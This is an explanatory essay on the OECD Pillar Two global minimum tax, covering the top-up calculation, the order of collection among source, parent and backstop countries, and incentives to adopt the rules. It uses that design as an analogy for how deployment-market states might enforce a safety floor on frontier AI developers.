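# The order of rules in the OECD global minimum tax as a model for a frontier AI safety floor

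## Why states undercut each other and what a global minimum is for

The global minimum tax is a set of rules meant to make large multinational groups pay at least 15% tax on their profit in every country where they operate. Governments negotiated it at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Its official names are Pillar Two and the GloBE rules. The rules do not require any country to raise its own tax rate. If a group pays too little in one country, the rules set the order in which countries may collect the difference: first that country itself, then the parent company's country, then any other country where the group operates. Other countries can therefore collect tax that one country declines to collect. This is relevant to the safety of advanced AI, where a few countries host the companies and many more feel the effects.

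### Tax competition as a prisoners' dilemma

Countries usually tax company profit where the company produces or books its income, and companies can move both. A government that cuts its rate may therefore draw investment or taxable profit away from a neighbour. Economists call this tax competition. In *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*, Devereux (2022) likens competition among a few large countries to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

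In a hypothetical example, countries B and C compete for $200 million in company profit, and each can tax it at 20% or 12%. The profit splits evenly if their rates are equal and moves entirely to the country with the lower rate if they differ.

| Tax revenue, $ million | C charges 20% | C charges 12% |
|---|---|---|
| **B charges 20%** | B 20, C 20 | B 0, C 24 |
| **B charges 12%** | B 24, C 0 | B 12, C 12 |

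B gains $4 million by cutting to 12% if C charges 20%, and if C already charges 12%, B has to cut as well or collect nothing. C faces the same choice, so both end up at 12% with $12 million each, when they could have had $20 million each by staying at 20%. If they were free to pick any rate, they would go below 12%, because either state could always capture the whole pool by charging slightly less than its rival.

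Real profit does not move so easily, and actual tax rates have fallen without collapsing. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), the average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019 and has since stayed at about 21.2%. The decline ended before governments agreed on a minimum in 2021, so the agreement cannot have stopped it. Revenue did not fall along with rates, so the phrase "race to the bottom" describes the rates better than the receipts. In low-income countries, corporate tax receipts rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, though they might have risen further without competition.

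Suppose B and C sign a treaty to charge 20%. The payoffs in the table stay the same, so each country still gains $4 million by breaking the treaty. Devereux compares such a deal to a price cartel, whose members all profit from the high price but are all tempted to undercut it. A cartel can hold if its members fear the consequences of a breach. If one breach sends both countries to 12% permanently, the country that cheats gains $4 million once and loses $8 million in every later year. On these figures, the treaty holds as long as each government values a dollar of revenue next year at least a third as much as a dollar this year.

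The treaty is harder to sustain when more countries take part. With ten countries and a pool of $1 billion, a country that cheats alone collects $120 million in the first year instead of $20 million, and the treaty survives only if governments value next year's revenue at about 93% of this year's or more.

Devereux points out that the threat is also believable only if the other countries would be no worse off carrying it out than letting the breach pass. This condition often fails against a small tax haven. For example, a haven with $10 million of domestic profit collects $2 million at a 20% tax rate. If it cuts the rate to 5% and draws in $100 million of profit from a large neighbour, it collects $5.5 million. The neighbour, which started with $1 billion of profit, still collects $180 million by taxing the remaining $900 million at 20%. Matching the haven's 5% rate would bring the lost profit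 back but leave the neighbour with only $50 million in revenue, so the haven knows it will not retaliate.

The prisoners' dilemma describes rivals of similar size better than it describes a haven and its neighbours. In *Tax Competition and Tax Co-operation in the EU*, Holzinger considers two explanations for why the European Union took 35 years to agree on the taxation of savings. The first is the prisoners' dilemma, and the second is the differing interests of countries with small and large tax bases. Holzinger finds limits in both, and notes that the second is not very good at predicting which policies governments actually prefer.

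### Paper profit and real investment

Countries compete for two things, the first of which is reported profit. A multinational group can place a patent in a low-tax subsidiary and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties for it, which moves income without moving any employees. The gain from this profit shifting depends mainly on the headline tax rates. Moving a dollar of profit from a country that taxes it at 20% to one that doesn't tax it saves 20 cents.

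States also compete for real investment, such as a factory or a research centre. Companies deciding where to invest consider deductions and allowances as well as the tax rate, along with workers, roads and suppliers. Only a limited number of countries can offer all of that, and Devereux argues that those countries could raise their rates together without changing how investment divides among them. Paper profit needs hardly any infrastructure, so even if 140 countries charged identical rates, groups could book their profit in a country outside the deal. To stop profit shifting, a minimum tax therefore has to cover a group's profit worldwide, including in countries that haven't joined.

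Devereux and Vella (2023), in *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition*, give an example of how that can work. A company from country A can earn $100 in either country B or country C, both of which tax it at 15%. Country A also taxes its companies' worldwide income at 15%. If A ignores the tax paid abroad, the company's total bill is $30, and C can attract the company by cutting its rate to 10%, which lowers the bill to $25. If A instead gives full credit for foreign tax, the bill is $15 in either country. If C then cuts its rate to 10%, A collects the remaining $5, so C gives up revenue without attracting the company.

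With the credit in place, C has no reason to undercut B, and neither needs to trust or punish the other. A still has to keep taxing, and its own companies have to stay there. In their example, Devereux and Vella set aside the possibility that those companies leave, but that problem shaped much of what followed.

The negotiating governments disagreed about which kind of competition to limit. Devereux and Vella recount that some wanted a measure only against profit shifting, in line with the older international view that a low tax rate is unobjectionable if the activity behind the profit takes place in the low-tax country. Others also wanted to limit competition for real activity. OECD papers from 2019 named both aims, but from January 2020 the references to a harmful race to the bottom disappeared, presumably because some governments objected to them. The final rules are a compromise that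 leaves a fixed allowance for payroll and tangible assets untaxed, so a country can still use low taxes to attract factories and staff, up to a point.

That allowance may redirect competition more than it reduces it. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (Chen and Sun, 2024) models a large and a small country that host the same multinational. Once the minimum rate is high enough, both countries set their own rates below it and collect the difference as a top-up. Profit shifting then ends, and the countries compete only for capital.

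### From the US tax of 2017 to the Model Rules

The United States acted first and alone when its 2017 tax reform put a minimum tax on the foreign income of US-controlled companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), companies first deducted 10% of the value of their tangible assets abroad, then half of the remaining income, and paid the ordinary 21% rate on the rest, for an effective rate of 10.5%. A 2025 law raised the effective rate to 12.6% from 2026 and removed the deduction for tangible assets.

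A country that taxes its own multinationals in this way gives them a reason to move the parent company elsewhere. No other country followed, and Devereux infers that other governments thought the cost too high to bear alone. In 2021 the Biden administration wanted to go further, with a domestic rate of 28% and a 21% minimum on foreign income, calculated country by country. This would have put US companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so the administration tried to persuade other countries to adopt a minimum too. *Yellen calls for minimum global corporate income tax* (Rugaber, 2021) reports that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen spoke of a "thirty-year race to the bottom" when she made this appeal in April.

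The OECD had already outlined the minimum in a policy note of January 2019, as one part of a two-part plan. The other part, Pillar One, would move some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. France and Germany favoured a minimum for their own reasons. A joint statement in July 2021 put the rate at "at least 15%", and the October statement, as the accounting firm EY noted, fixed it at 15%, with the support of 136 of the 140 countries and territories in the talks. Horobin and Gottlieb (2021) reported in *Global corporate tax deal gets support from 136 countries* that the 136 included every member of the G20, the European Union and the OECD. But as Devereux notes, a country could support the agreement without having to put the tax into its own law.

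On 20 December 2021 the OECD published the *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, which countries could copy into their laws. The text runs to about 45 pages, plus 15 of definitions. According to the OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell*, the rules cover groups that operate in more than one country and have consolidated revenue of at least €750 million. They exclude government bodies, international organisations, non-profits, pension funds, investment funds and real estate funds.

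The text also newly gave the country where the profit arises the first chance to collect the top-up, a major concession to low-tax countries that appeared only after they had signed. Devereux therefore finds it unclear what governments believed they were agreeing to in October. The terms changed again in January 2026, when the OECD published a package that exempts groups with a US parent from top-up tax collected by any country other than the one where the profit arises.

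### The same problem in AI safety

Frontier AI developers are the small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in almost every country use their models. A developer's home state is the state where it has its headquarters. A deployment-market state is one where the developer's models are sold or used but the developer is headquartered elsewhere. One state can be both. The United States, for example, is the home state of its own developers and a deployment-market state for Chinese ones.

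Home states have reasons to regulate developers lightly. The companies bring jobs, tax revenue and strategic weight, and a government may fear that strict rules would drive them out or let foreign rivals get ahead. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 opinion article published by the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that if one country demands strict stress tests of advanced models and another does not, developers may shift their work to the second, and regulation may loosen much as tax rates fell. Marwala names no developer that has moved, so the incentive is plausible but such moves are not yet a documented pattern.

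A second reason, which has no close counterpart in the tax table, is that part of the harm from an unsafe model would fall abroad. Suppose a safeguard costs the home state 10 units in lost business and prevents an expected harm of 30, of which a fifth would fall at home. The home state's benefit is only 6, so it does not require the safeguard, even though the worldwide benefit would be three times the cost. These figures are invented, and different ones could change the result. If the harm would also fall heavily on the home state, its own interest may be reason enough to require the safeguard. The cost also depends on what other states do, since a developer has little to gain from moving if every other state requires the same safeguard.

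A safety floor is a minimum set of safeguards that every frontier AI developer must meet, wherever it is based. States could try to agree on one by treaty, but they would face the same temptation to cheat as B and C. The global minimum tax suggests that the states where AI is used might instead be able to enforce a minimum that a developer's home state declines to set.

Devereux, Vella, Chen and Sun write only about tax, so applying their work to AI is an inference. Devereux gives it some initial support by observing that governments feel little pressure to cut value added tax, because it falls where the customer is and a business cannot easily move its customers. A frontier AI developer can move its headquarters, but its users in Brazil or France stay where they are.

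## How the top-up tax is calculated and which country collects it

Under the Model Rules, a group calculates its top-up tax separately for each country where it earns profit, and a fixed order then determines which government collects the tax. With a few exceptions, the amount is the same whichever government collects it.

### How much a group owes

Suppose a group has its parent company in country U and subsidiaries in countries X, Y and Z. The subsidiary in Z earns a profit of $100 million, which Z taxes at 5%. The subsidiary has a payroll of $40 million and $60 million of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. The formulas below come from the Model Rules in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021). The right-hand column applies them to the subsidiary in Z, in millions of dollars.

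| Step | Formula | Subsidiary in Z |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate | taxes paid in the country ÷ profit there | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| Top-up percentage | 15% − effective tax rate | 15% − 5% = 10% |
| Excess profit | profit − 5% of payroll − 5% of tangible assets | 100 − 2 − 3 = 95 |
| Top-up tax | top-up percentage × excess profit | 10% × 95 = 9.5 |

The full formula for the last step also adds any top-up tax that results from corrections to earlier years and subtracts any qualifying domestic top-up tax that Z charges on the same profit. This subtraction gives Z the first claim to the money.

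The profit figure comes from the group's financial accounts, with some adjustments, not from the subsidiary's tax return. A country with a high headline rate can therefore still have low-taxed profit. If it charges 20% but lets a company exclude half of its accounting profit from taxable income, the company's effective rate is 10%. Only taxes on income count towards the effective rate. Devereux and Vella list payroll, property and indirect taxes such as VAT among those that don't.

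A group pools the profits and taxes of all its subsidiaries in a country before calculating its effective rate there. If the group had a second subsidiary in Z that earned 50 and paid 12.5 in tax, the two together would have paid 17.5 on a profit of 150. The effective rate in Z would rise from 5% to 11.7%, and the top-up percentage would fall from 10% to 3.3%. The group can't pool across countries, so high taxes in X don't reduce what it owes on its profit in Z.

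A group may treat its top-up tax in a country as zero if, over three years, its average revenue there is less than €10 million and its average profit is less than €1 million. The rules also exclude most income from international shipping.

### A minimum of 15% on excess profit

If Z charged no tax at all, the group would owe 15% of 95, or 14.25, on a profit of 100. That is the least it can pay under these formulas, so the minimum is 15% of excess profit and not 15% of all profit. For any local effective rate below 15%, the group's total tax is:

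total tax = 15% × excess profit + local effective rate × allowance

The group deducts an allowance for payroll and tangible assets, which is 5 in this case. With Z's rate at 5%, Z charges 5 and the top-up adds 9.5, for a total of 14.5. This equals 15% of the 95 in profit above the allowance (14.25) plus 5% of the allowance itself (0.25). The group pays the full 15 only if Z's own rate reaches 15%.

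The allowance makes little difference to this subsidiary because it has few staff and assets for the profit it reports. A factory with the same profit of 100, a payroll of 600 and tangible assets of 800 could deduct 70, leaving 30 of excess profit and a top-up of 3. Its total tax would be 8, or 4.5 if Z charged no tax.

The allowance began in 2023 at 10% of payroll and 8% of tangible assets, and both percentages fall every year until they reach 5% in 2033. For financial years that begin in 2026 they are 9.4% and 7.4%. At those rates the subsidiary in Z would deduct 8.2 and owe 9.18 instead of 9.5. The rest of this example uses the permanent 5%.

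Devereux, Paraknewitz and Simmler (2023), in *Empirical evidence on the global minimum tax*, estimated how much profit the allowance exempts from the tax. They applied the formula to the 2019 accounts of 43,564 foreign-owned companies in 22 EU countries and the United Kingdom. The allowance would have covered 37% of the companies' total profit at the starting percentages and 23% at the final 5%. The minimum tax would then be about 9.5% of total profit at the start and 11.6% after ten years, well below the headline rate of 15%.

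Those estimates depend heavily on a few very profitable companies. The main calculation leaves out the 5% of companies with the highest profit relative to sales, since some of their profit may be dividends and other income that isn't taxable. When Devereux and colleagues left out only the top 1%, the shares fell to 28% and 18%. They also assumed that companies would not change their behaviour, but a group short of allowance could buy a domestic company that has more than it can use.

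At the starting percentages, the allowance covers 36% of foreign-owned companies' profit in Germany but only 12% in Luxembourg and 8% in Malta. Luxembourg and Malta both have a reputation for favourable tax treatment, and the low figures are consistent with the view that groups report profit there without much staff or equipment. The top-up tax therefore applies to a larger share of the profit that is easiest to move.

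### Which country collects

Three kinds of tax can collect the 9.5, and each belongs to a different country:

- **Domestic top-up tax.** Z, where the subsidiary reports the profit, can charge the top-up itself. The official name is the qualified domestic minimum top-up tax, or QDMTT.
- **Income inclusion rule.** U, the parent company's country, can charge the parent for top-up tax on its low-taxed subsidiaries abroad.
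- **Undertaxed profits rule.** X and Y, where the group has other subsidiaries, can charge whatever remains. This rule is the backstop.

The table gives the result for four combinations of these rules. Z also keeps the 5 from its ordinary tax in every case.

| Rules in force | Z collects | U collects | X collects | Y collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Z has a domestic top-up tax | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
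| (b) Z has none; U has an income inclusion rule | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Neither Z nor U acts; X and Y have the undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| (d) As in (c), but Y has not adopted the rule | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |

In case (a) the other three countries collect nothing, whether or not they have adopted their own rules, because the formula subtracts Z's 9.5 from the top-up tax, leaving zero. In case (b) the parent company pays U, and the backstop falls to zero because U has already charged the full amount.

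Case (c) requires a way to divide the money. The Model Rules give each country a percentage that depends half on employees and half on tangible assets:

X's share = 50% × (employees in X ÷ employees in all countries with the rule) + 50% × (tangible assets in X ÷ tangible assets in all countries with the rule)

Suppose the group has 1,000 employees and $400 million of tangible assets across X and Y, with 750 of the employees and $180 million of the assets in X. X has 75% of the employees and 45% of the assets, so its share is half of 75% plus half of 45%, or 60%, which comes to 5.7. Y has the other 25% and 55%, so its share is 40%, or 3.8.

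This formula resembles the allowance, but it measures labour by the number of full-time equivalent employees rather than by spending on staff. A worker on a low wage therefore counts as much as a worker on a high one. The count also includes contractors who take part in the group's ordinary operations. Sales don't count, so a country where the group has millions of customers but no staff or tangible assets collects nothing. This seriously limits the backstop as a model for states where people use AI systems that companies elsewhere develop.

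In case (d), the formula leaves out Y's employees and assets because it counts only countries with a qualified undertaxed profits rule in force. X now has 100% of the employees and assets counted, so it collects the full 9.5. The group's bill stays the same, but the 3.8 that Y would have collected goes to X. Losing that revenue may or may not give Y enough reason to adopt the rule, but the formula keeps a group's tax from falling when some of its host countries stay out.

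For the top-up to be collected, at least one country with a rule must still have a claim on the group. If no country in the example had adopted any of the three rules, no country would collect the 9.5. Under the January 2026 exemption, a group with a US parent could also avoid the top-up in cases (b), (c) and (d), but not in case (a).

### Holding companies and outside shareholders

Many groups have holding companies between the parent and its subsidiaries, and the income inclusion rule can apply to a holding company when it doesn't apply to the parent. Suppose the parent in U owns a holding company in country V, which owns the subsidiary in Z. If Z and U have no rule but V has an income inclusion rule, the holding company pays 9.5 to V, and X and Y get nothing. If U later adopts the rule, U collects the tax instead of V, because the parent is higher in the ownership chain and the rule applies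 from the top down.

The holding company pays top-up tax only on the share of the subsidiary it owns. If it owned 80% and the parent in U owned the other 20% directly, V would collect 7.6 and the countries with the undertaxed profits rule would collect the remaining 1.9.

The total can fall when investors outside the group own part of the low-taxed subsidiary, as Noked (2022) explains in *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals*. If they own 20% of the subsidiary in Z and U applies the income inclusion rule, U collects only the parent's share, 7.6. The other 1.9 apparently goes uncollected, because the backstop drops to zero once all the parent's shares come under an income inclusion rule. Z could still collect the full 9.5 if its domestic top-up tax ignored who owns the subsidiary. X and Y could also collect 9.5 if neither Z nor U acted, since the backstop formula makes no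 deduction for outside owners.

The Model Rules make an exception to the top-down order to close a similar gap higher up the chain. If outsiders hold more than 20% of a holding company, its country collects before the ultimate parent's country does. Suppose the parent in U owns 70% of the holding company in V, and the holding company owns all of the subsidiary in Z. U could collect only 70% of the top-up, or 6.65, while V can collect the full 9.5. V therefore collects first, and U reduces its charge to zero because V has already taxed the parent's share.

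### How the backstop raises the money

X has no direct claim on the subsidiary in Z, which is neither located in X nor owned by a company there. But X can raise the tax bill of the group's companies in X. Under the OECD Model Rules, X denies those companies tax deductions, or makes an equivalent adjustment, until they have paid extra tax equal to X's share of the top-up.

A company normally deducts costs such as wages and interest before it pays tax. If X has a tax rate of 25% and needs to collect 5.7, it disallows deductions for 22.8 of those costs, since 25% of 22.8 is 5.7. Y, with a rate of 20%, would disallow 19 to collect 3.8. The companies in X and Y pay more tax because a sister company in Z paid too little.

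The method can fail for a time if the group's local companies earn little. Suppose they have revenue of 10 and costs of 20 in X. Even if X disallows all 20, they have only 10 of taxable income and pay 2.5, which leaves X short by 3.2. X carries the 3.2 forward to later years. Until it has collected the full amount, X normally gets no share of any new top-up tax from that group, and its employees and assets drop out of the formula, so Y would collect all of the new tax.

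X also needs information about the whole group, including parts in countries that may not want to help. Groups must file a standard return showing their ownership structure, their effective tax rate in each country and how any top-up tax is divided. The parent can file it once in U if U has an agreement to exchange these returns with X. If X has no such agreement with U, or with another country where the group files, the subsidiary in X or another local company in the group must file the return with X's tax authority. U's government therefore can't block the backstop by refusing to share data. The return is due 15 months after the end of the financial year, or 18 months in the first year.

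The undertaxed profits rule also applies to profit in the parent's own country, which the income inclusion rule leaves out because it covers only subsidiaries abroad. Suppose the parent company earns 200 in U, and U's tax incentives reduce its effective rate to 9%. With a payroll of 100 and tangible assets of 100, its excess profit is 190, and the top-up is 6% of that, or 11.4. U can collect this with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, X and Y divide the 11.4 in the same proportions as before, with 6.84 going to X and 4.56 to Y.

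Even if the parent's government chose those incentives for its own reasons, two other countries would still tax the result. This is the part of the rules closest to the situation of a home state that sets no safety floor for its own AI developers. According to Noked, the OECD's earlier plan would have capped the backstop for profit in the parent's country, but the Model Rules dropped the cap. A narrow exemption remains for groups that have only begun to expand abroad. It covers groups that operate in at most six countries and have no more than €50 million of tangible assets outside their main one, and it generally lasts five years.

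### What makes a country's rules qualified

A country's rules count in the order only if they are "qualified". The Model Rules set three conditions for a domestic top-up tax. The tax must measure excess profit in a way equivalent to the common rules, it must raise the tax on that profit to the 15% minimum, and the country must administer it consistently with the outcomes the common rules provide for. An income inclusion rule or an undertaxed profits rule must be equivalent to the corresponding articles of the Model Rules, and the country must apply it consistently with those same outcomes.

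Under all three, a country also loses qualified status if it provides benefits related to the rules. Noked gives the example of a subsidy based on how much domestic top-up tax a company has paid. If Z collected 9.5 and returned it through such a subsidy, other countries could refuse to recognise Z's tax and charge the top-up themselves. Z could still spend the revenue on roads or schools that also help the company.

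Whether a country's rule qualifies directly affects what other countries may collect. If Z's domestic tax qualifies, U must subtract it in full from the top-up. Otherwise, the group loses that credit and both countries may tax the same profit. Likewise, an income inclusion rule in U reduces the backstop only if it qualifies, and X's employees and assets enter the allocation formula only if X's undertaxed profits rule qualifies. Each government therefore has to decide whether other governments' laws qualify before it can apply its own.

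The standard for that judgment is partly outside the Model Rules, because the definitions also refer to the official Commentary, which governments approved in March 2022 along with a set of worked examples. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2024) contains an updated version of the Commentary, so the details of what a country must do can change after it has passed its law. The Model Rules left the procedures for coordination to the Inclusive Framework, the body of governments that negotiated the rules.

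No treaty sets the order of collection. The OECD's 2020 Blueprint, *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation*, observed that countries could adopt the main rules through domestic law, but only a multilateral convention could make the coordination between them legally binding. Under the 2021 agreement, countries that adopt the rules must follow the common design, and all members accept that others may apply the rules, including their order of priority. When U lets Z collect the tax, it does so because U's own law requires it.

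### How the low-tax country moved to the front

The Blueprint used a different order, in which the parent's country came first, through the income inclusion rule, followed by the countries with the backstop. Z had no special top-up tax of its own, but it could still raise its ordinary tax, which would increase the effective rate and leave less for other countries to collect. The Blueprint also in effect gave priority to a separate withholding tax that countries could charge on certain payments to low-taxed companies in the same group. That tax required changes to bilateral treaties.

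The backstop, then called the undertaxed payments rule, was also narrower. It divided the top-up according to payments within the group. If companies in X had paid royalties of 30 to the subsidiary in Z and companies in Y had paid 10, X would have had first claim to three quarters of the 9.5, about 7.1, and Y to about 2.4. A further step divided any remainder according to the companies' net spending on transactions with the rest of the group. The OECD also capped each company's charge based on its deductible payments within the group.

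The Blueprint described this rule as a way for countries to protect themselves against payments that erode their tax base. Under the Model Rules formula, X can collect even if its companies have never paid anything to Z. The original justification fits this version poorly, since X may be taxing profit that was never shifted out of X. Most writers now read UTPR as "undertaxed profits rule", which describes the newer version better.

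Critics had objected to giving the parent company's country the first right to collect the tax, since most large groups have their headquarters in rich countries. Noked quotes a joint submission from December 2020 in which the Tax Justice Network, Oxfam and other organisations said the proposed rules discriminated against developing countries. They wanted the country where the profit arises to collect first.

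The domestic top-up tax, a late addition to the Model Rules of December 2021, gave country Z the option to collect the money before either of the other two rules applied. The order of those two rules did not change, but the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation concluded in its policy brief *Pillar 2* that the addition "effectively alters the rule order".

The Blueprint had already mentioned that a country could raise its effective rate with a domestic minimum tax on the same base, but it left unclear how other countries would treat a tax modelled on the top-up tax. Noked saw a risk that two countries would both tax the same profit and then argue about which had priority. The Model Rules removed much of that risk by subtracting a qualified domestic tax directly from the top-up tax.

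Subtracting the domestic tax is more precise than the alternative, which was to count it as part of Z's ordinary tax. In the example, Z's taxes of 5 and 9.5 would then give an effective rate of 14.5%, half a percentage point below the minimum, so U could charge another 0.5% of 95, or about 0.48. With the subtraction, Z's 9.5 leaves no top-up tax for U to collect. Noked considers the results of the two methods largely similar, and the gap is small here, but it would be wider for a subsidiary with a larger allowance.

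Guidance issued in February 2023 strengthened Z's position again. Many countries have older controlled foreign company rules, which tax a parent on some of its foreign subsidiaries' income. The common formula normally counts such a tax towards the subsidiary's effective rate. If U charged 3 on the profit in Z, the rate would rise to 8%, and the top-up would fall to 7% of 95, or 6.65. Under the guidance, countries must ignore these taxes when they calculate a domestic top-up tax, so Z can collect the full 9.5. U may still charge its 3, as Devereux and colleagues point out, and the group's total bill then depends on whether U gives credit for what Z has collected.

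Noked expected that under the new order, the income inclusion rule and the backstop would raise little money if most countries adopted domestic top-up taxes. Parent countries would then gain mainly because groups had less reason to shift profit away from them. The main use of the two rules would be to give low-tax countries a reason to collect the tax first.

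## Whether countries gain by adopting the rules

A directive binds European Union members to the global minimum tax, but no other country has to adopt it. A standard is self-enforcing if states follow it without an outside enforcer because doing so serves them better than staying out. Devereux argues that the minimum tax works this way once a few large countries adopt it. Wei Cui, a tax scholar at the University of British Columbia, argues that most parent countries would do better to withdraw. Devereux and Cui disagree mainly about what governments want and whether the countries that hold the backstop have good reason to use it.

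### How each rule gives a reason to adopt the next

Suppose every large country except U adopts the income inclusion rule, and no country adopts the backstop. Companies based in U escape the tax on their foreign profit, and companies based elsewhere have a reason to move their parent company to U. As with a price cartel, the more countries join, the more U gains by holding out.

Devereux sees the undertaxed profits rule as the threat that holds the cartel together. In the example from the previous section, a group with its parent in U owes a top-up of $9.5 million on its profit in Z and has other subsidiaries in X and Y. If U stays out, X collects $5.7 million and Y collects $3.8 million. The group pays as much as it would have paid under U's own rule, so U gives up the revenue without becoming more attractive to parent companies. X and Y also gain revenue by carrying out the threat, whereas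 a large country that matches a haven's tax rate loses most of its own revenue.

Z faces a similar choice. If another country will collect the 9.5 anyway, Z attracts nobody by not collecting it, and may as well charge a domestic top-up tax. The later rules in the order thus give countries a reason to adopt the earlier ones. The backstop gives U a reason to adopt the income inclusion rule, and the two together give Z a reason to collect first.

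Z can do this without raising its ordinary corporate tax. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation noted that some countries may have a reason to cut that tax, perhaps to zero, and collect 15% of excess profit instead. The factory in the previous section would then pay 4.5 in tax instead of 8, all of it to Z. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) lists Bahrain, Bulgaria, Hungary, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that joined while keeping their ordinary rates below 15%. Countries can still compete by lowering their taxes to the minimum. Without it, Devereux notes, competition for a single investment could end in a subsidy.

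Refundable tax credits, which a government pays out in cash if the company owes too little tax to use them, let a country tax somewhat below the floor. The rules count such a credit as income, not as a tax cut. Suppose Z charges the subsidiary 15 on its profit of 100 and then grants a credit of 5. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the effective rate would fall to 10% and the top-up would be 4.75, cancelling nearly all of the benefit. Because the credit counts as income, the effective rate is 15 ÷ 105, or 14.3%, and the top-up is about 0.7, so the group keeps most of the 5. Devereux left open how much countries would use such credits, since paying cash to companies is expensive and invites fraud.

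Mason (2022), in *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery*, describes the rules as a series of "fiscal fail-safes" in which, if one country does not tax, another does so automatically. The OECD had used the idea before, against financial instruments that one country treats as debt and another as equity, which let a company deduct the interest in the first country while the recipient paid no tax on it in the second. Under the OECD's remedy, the payer's country refuses the deduction, and if it does not, the recipient's country taxes the payment. Either country can close the gap alone, which matters because some countries had deliberately left it open.

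The minimum tax extends this from two countries to every country where a group has staff or assets. If a group will pay 15% whatever its host or parent country does, each country does best to adopt the tax and move up the order in which countries can collect it. Mason interprets Switzerland's proposal to amend its constitution for the tax as a response to this incentive. Mason's title comes from a tax congress in Berlin, where Claus Staringer of the Vienna University of Economics and Business praised the design as "diabolical engineering" and Pascal Saint-Amans, the OECD's outgoing tax chief, praised its "devilish logic".

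The obstacle Mason identifies is the EU's own procedure. An EU tax directive needs the consent of every member state, and in 2022 first Poland and then Hungary held up the directive on the minimum tax. Neither has an economy large enough to resist the tax from outside the EU, but either could stop all 27 members from adopting it together. Both eventually gave way, and the EU adopted the directive that December. The backstop works against a holdout only if the other countries can act without the holdout's permission.

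### How many companies the backstop can reach

Nearly 140 countries supported the agreement, but Devereux thinks the G7, seven large rich economies, would probably have been enough. That depends on whether multinationals with a parent company in one G7 country also have subsidiaries in the others, because otherwise no other G7 country has a local company to tax.

Martin Simmler, an economist at the Oxford centre, examined this using the 2018 accounts of 11,334 company groups above the €750 million revenue threshold. US multinationals with no subsidiary in another G7 country earned only 4% of all US multinationals' profit, while those with a subsidiary in Canada earned 91%. Among UK multinationals, those with a US subsidiary earned 94% of the profit, so a US backstop alone could in principle reach almost all of it if the UK did not adopt the rules.

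Devereux and colleagues published the data in 2023 and added a test for the EU. The table gives the results for several parent countries.

| Parent's country | Total profit, € billion | Share earned by groups with no subsidiary in another G7 country | Share earned by groups with subsidiaries in at least two EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 949 | 4% | 84% |
| Japan | 366 | 5% | 76% |
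| United Kingdom | 223 | 3% | 97% |
| China | 137 | not calculated | 16% |
| South Korea | 102 | not calculated | 79% |
| Australia | 71 | not calculated | 37% |

For all multinationals in the data, the figure in the last column is 77%. Devereux and colleagues conclude that the EU alone may well be a critical mass, meaning a group of adopters large enough to give other countries a reason to follow. China is the main exception, because even if the United States, Japan and the UK joined the EU, only 39% of Chinese groups' profit would belong to groups with subsidiaries in two or more of those countries. The backstop is a much weaker threat against a large economy whose companies earn most of their money without a presence abroad.

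Subsidiary locations were available for only 5,878 of the 11,334 groups, though Devereux saw no sign of systematic bias in which groups were missing. The percentages refer to a group's whole profit, most of which may already be taxed enough.

A more serious limitation is that these figures count every subsidiary, however small. A country that hosts only a subsidiary can charge a group at most what the group earns there, because above that amount the group would do better to leave. Cui illustrates this with a group that earns 3 in Z, 2 in X and 2 in its parent's country, U. X can take no more than 2 of the profit in Z. U could take all 3, since the parent owns that profit and cannot escape by closing a branch. A US group with a sales office in Canada therefore counts toward the 91%, but Canada may have little to collect from. The percentages are best read as an upper limit on what the backstop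 can reach.

### Why the parent's country may lose

Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, also accepts that governments act in their own interest. Devereux's argument is mostly about tax revenue, but Cui assumes that a government wants to maximise national income, which includes the foreign profits of its own multinationals. U's national income stays the same when U taxes one of these companies, because the money stays in the country, but falls when Z taxes it.

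The table applies this to the 9.5 from the example, assuming that residents of U own the whole group and that the group does not move its profit.

| Rules in force | Who collects the 9.5 | Change in U's tax revenue | Change in U's national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| U's income inclusion rule | U | +9.5 | 0 |
| U's income inclusion rule and Z's domestic top-up tax | Z | 0 | −9.5 |
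| Only the backstop in X and Y | X and Y | 0 | −9.5 |

If U adopts the income inclusion rule, Z responds with a domestic top-up tax, and U ends up with no revenue and 9.5 less income than it had with no rules. In Cui's view, a government that foresees this will not adopt the rule. Z has no reason to keep its top-up tax unless another country would otherwise collect the revenue, so the two rules undermine each other. Cui expects early adopters to repeal their rules for the same reasons. U repeals its rule without losing revenue, its companies look for countries without a top-up tax, and Z repeals its own tax to keep them.

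Z could even protect itself in advance by charging the top-up only to groups whose parent country has an income inclusion rule. U would then know that its own rule had directly caused the loss. Cui found nothing in the Model Rules that forbids such a selective charge, although EU countries must apply their top-up taxes to domestic groups as well.

Cui uses German figures to estimate the size of the loss. *The Revenue Effect of a Global Effective Minimum Tax* (Fuest and Neumeier, 2022) uses the tax authorities' country-by-country reports for 3,613 multinationals active in Germany from 2016 to 2019, 434 of them headquartered there. The German groups earned an average of €128 billion a year abroad and paid less than 15% tax on €74 billion of it. If nothing else changed, an income inclusion rule would bring Germany €5.1–6.7 billion a year, depending on the size of the allowance for payroll and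 assets. If all low-tax countries raised their own taxes to 15%, Germany would gain only €1.7–1.9 billion, all of it from profit that companies no longer shifted abroad.

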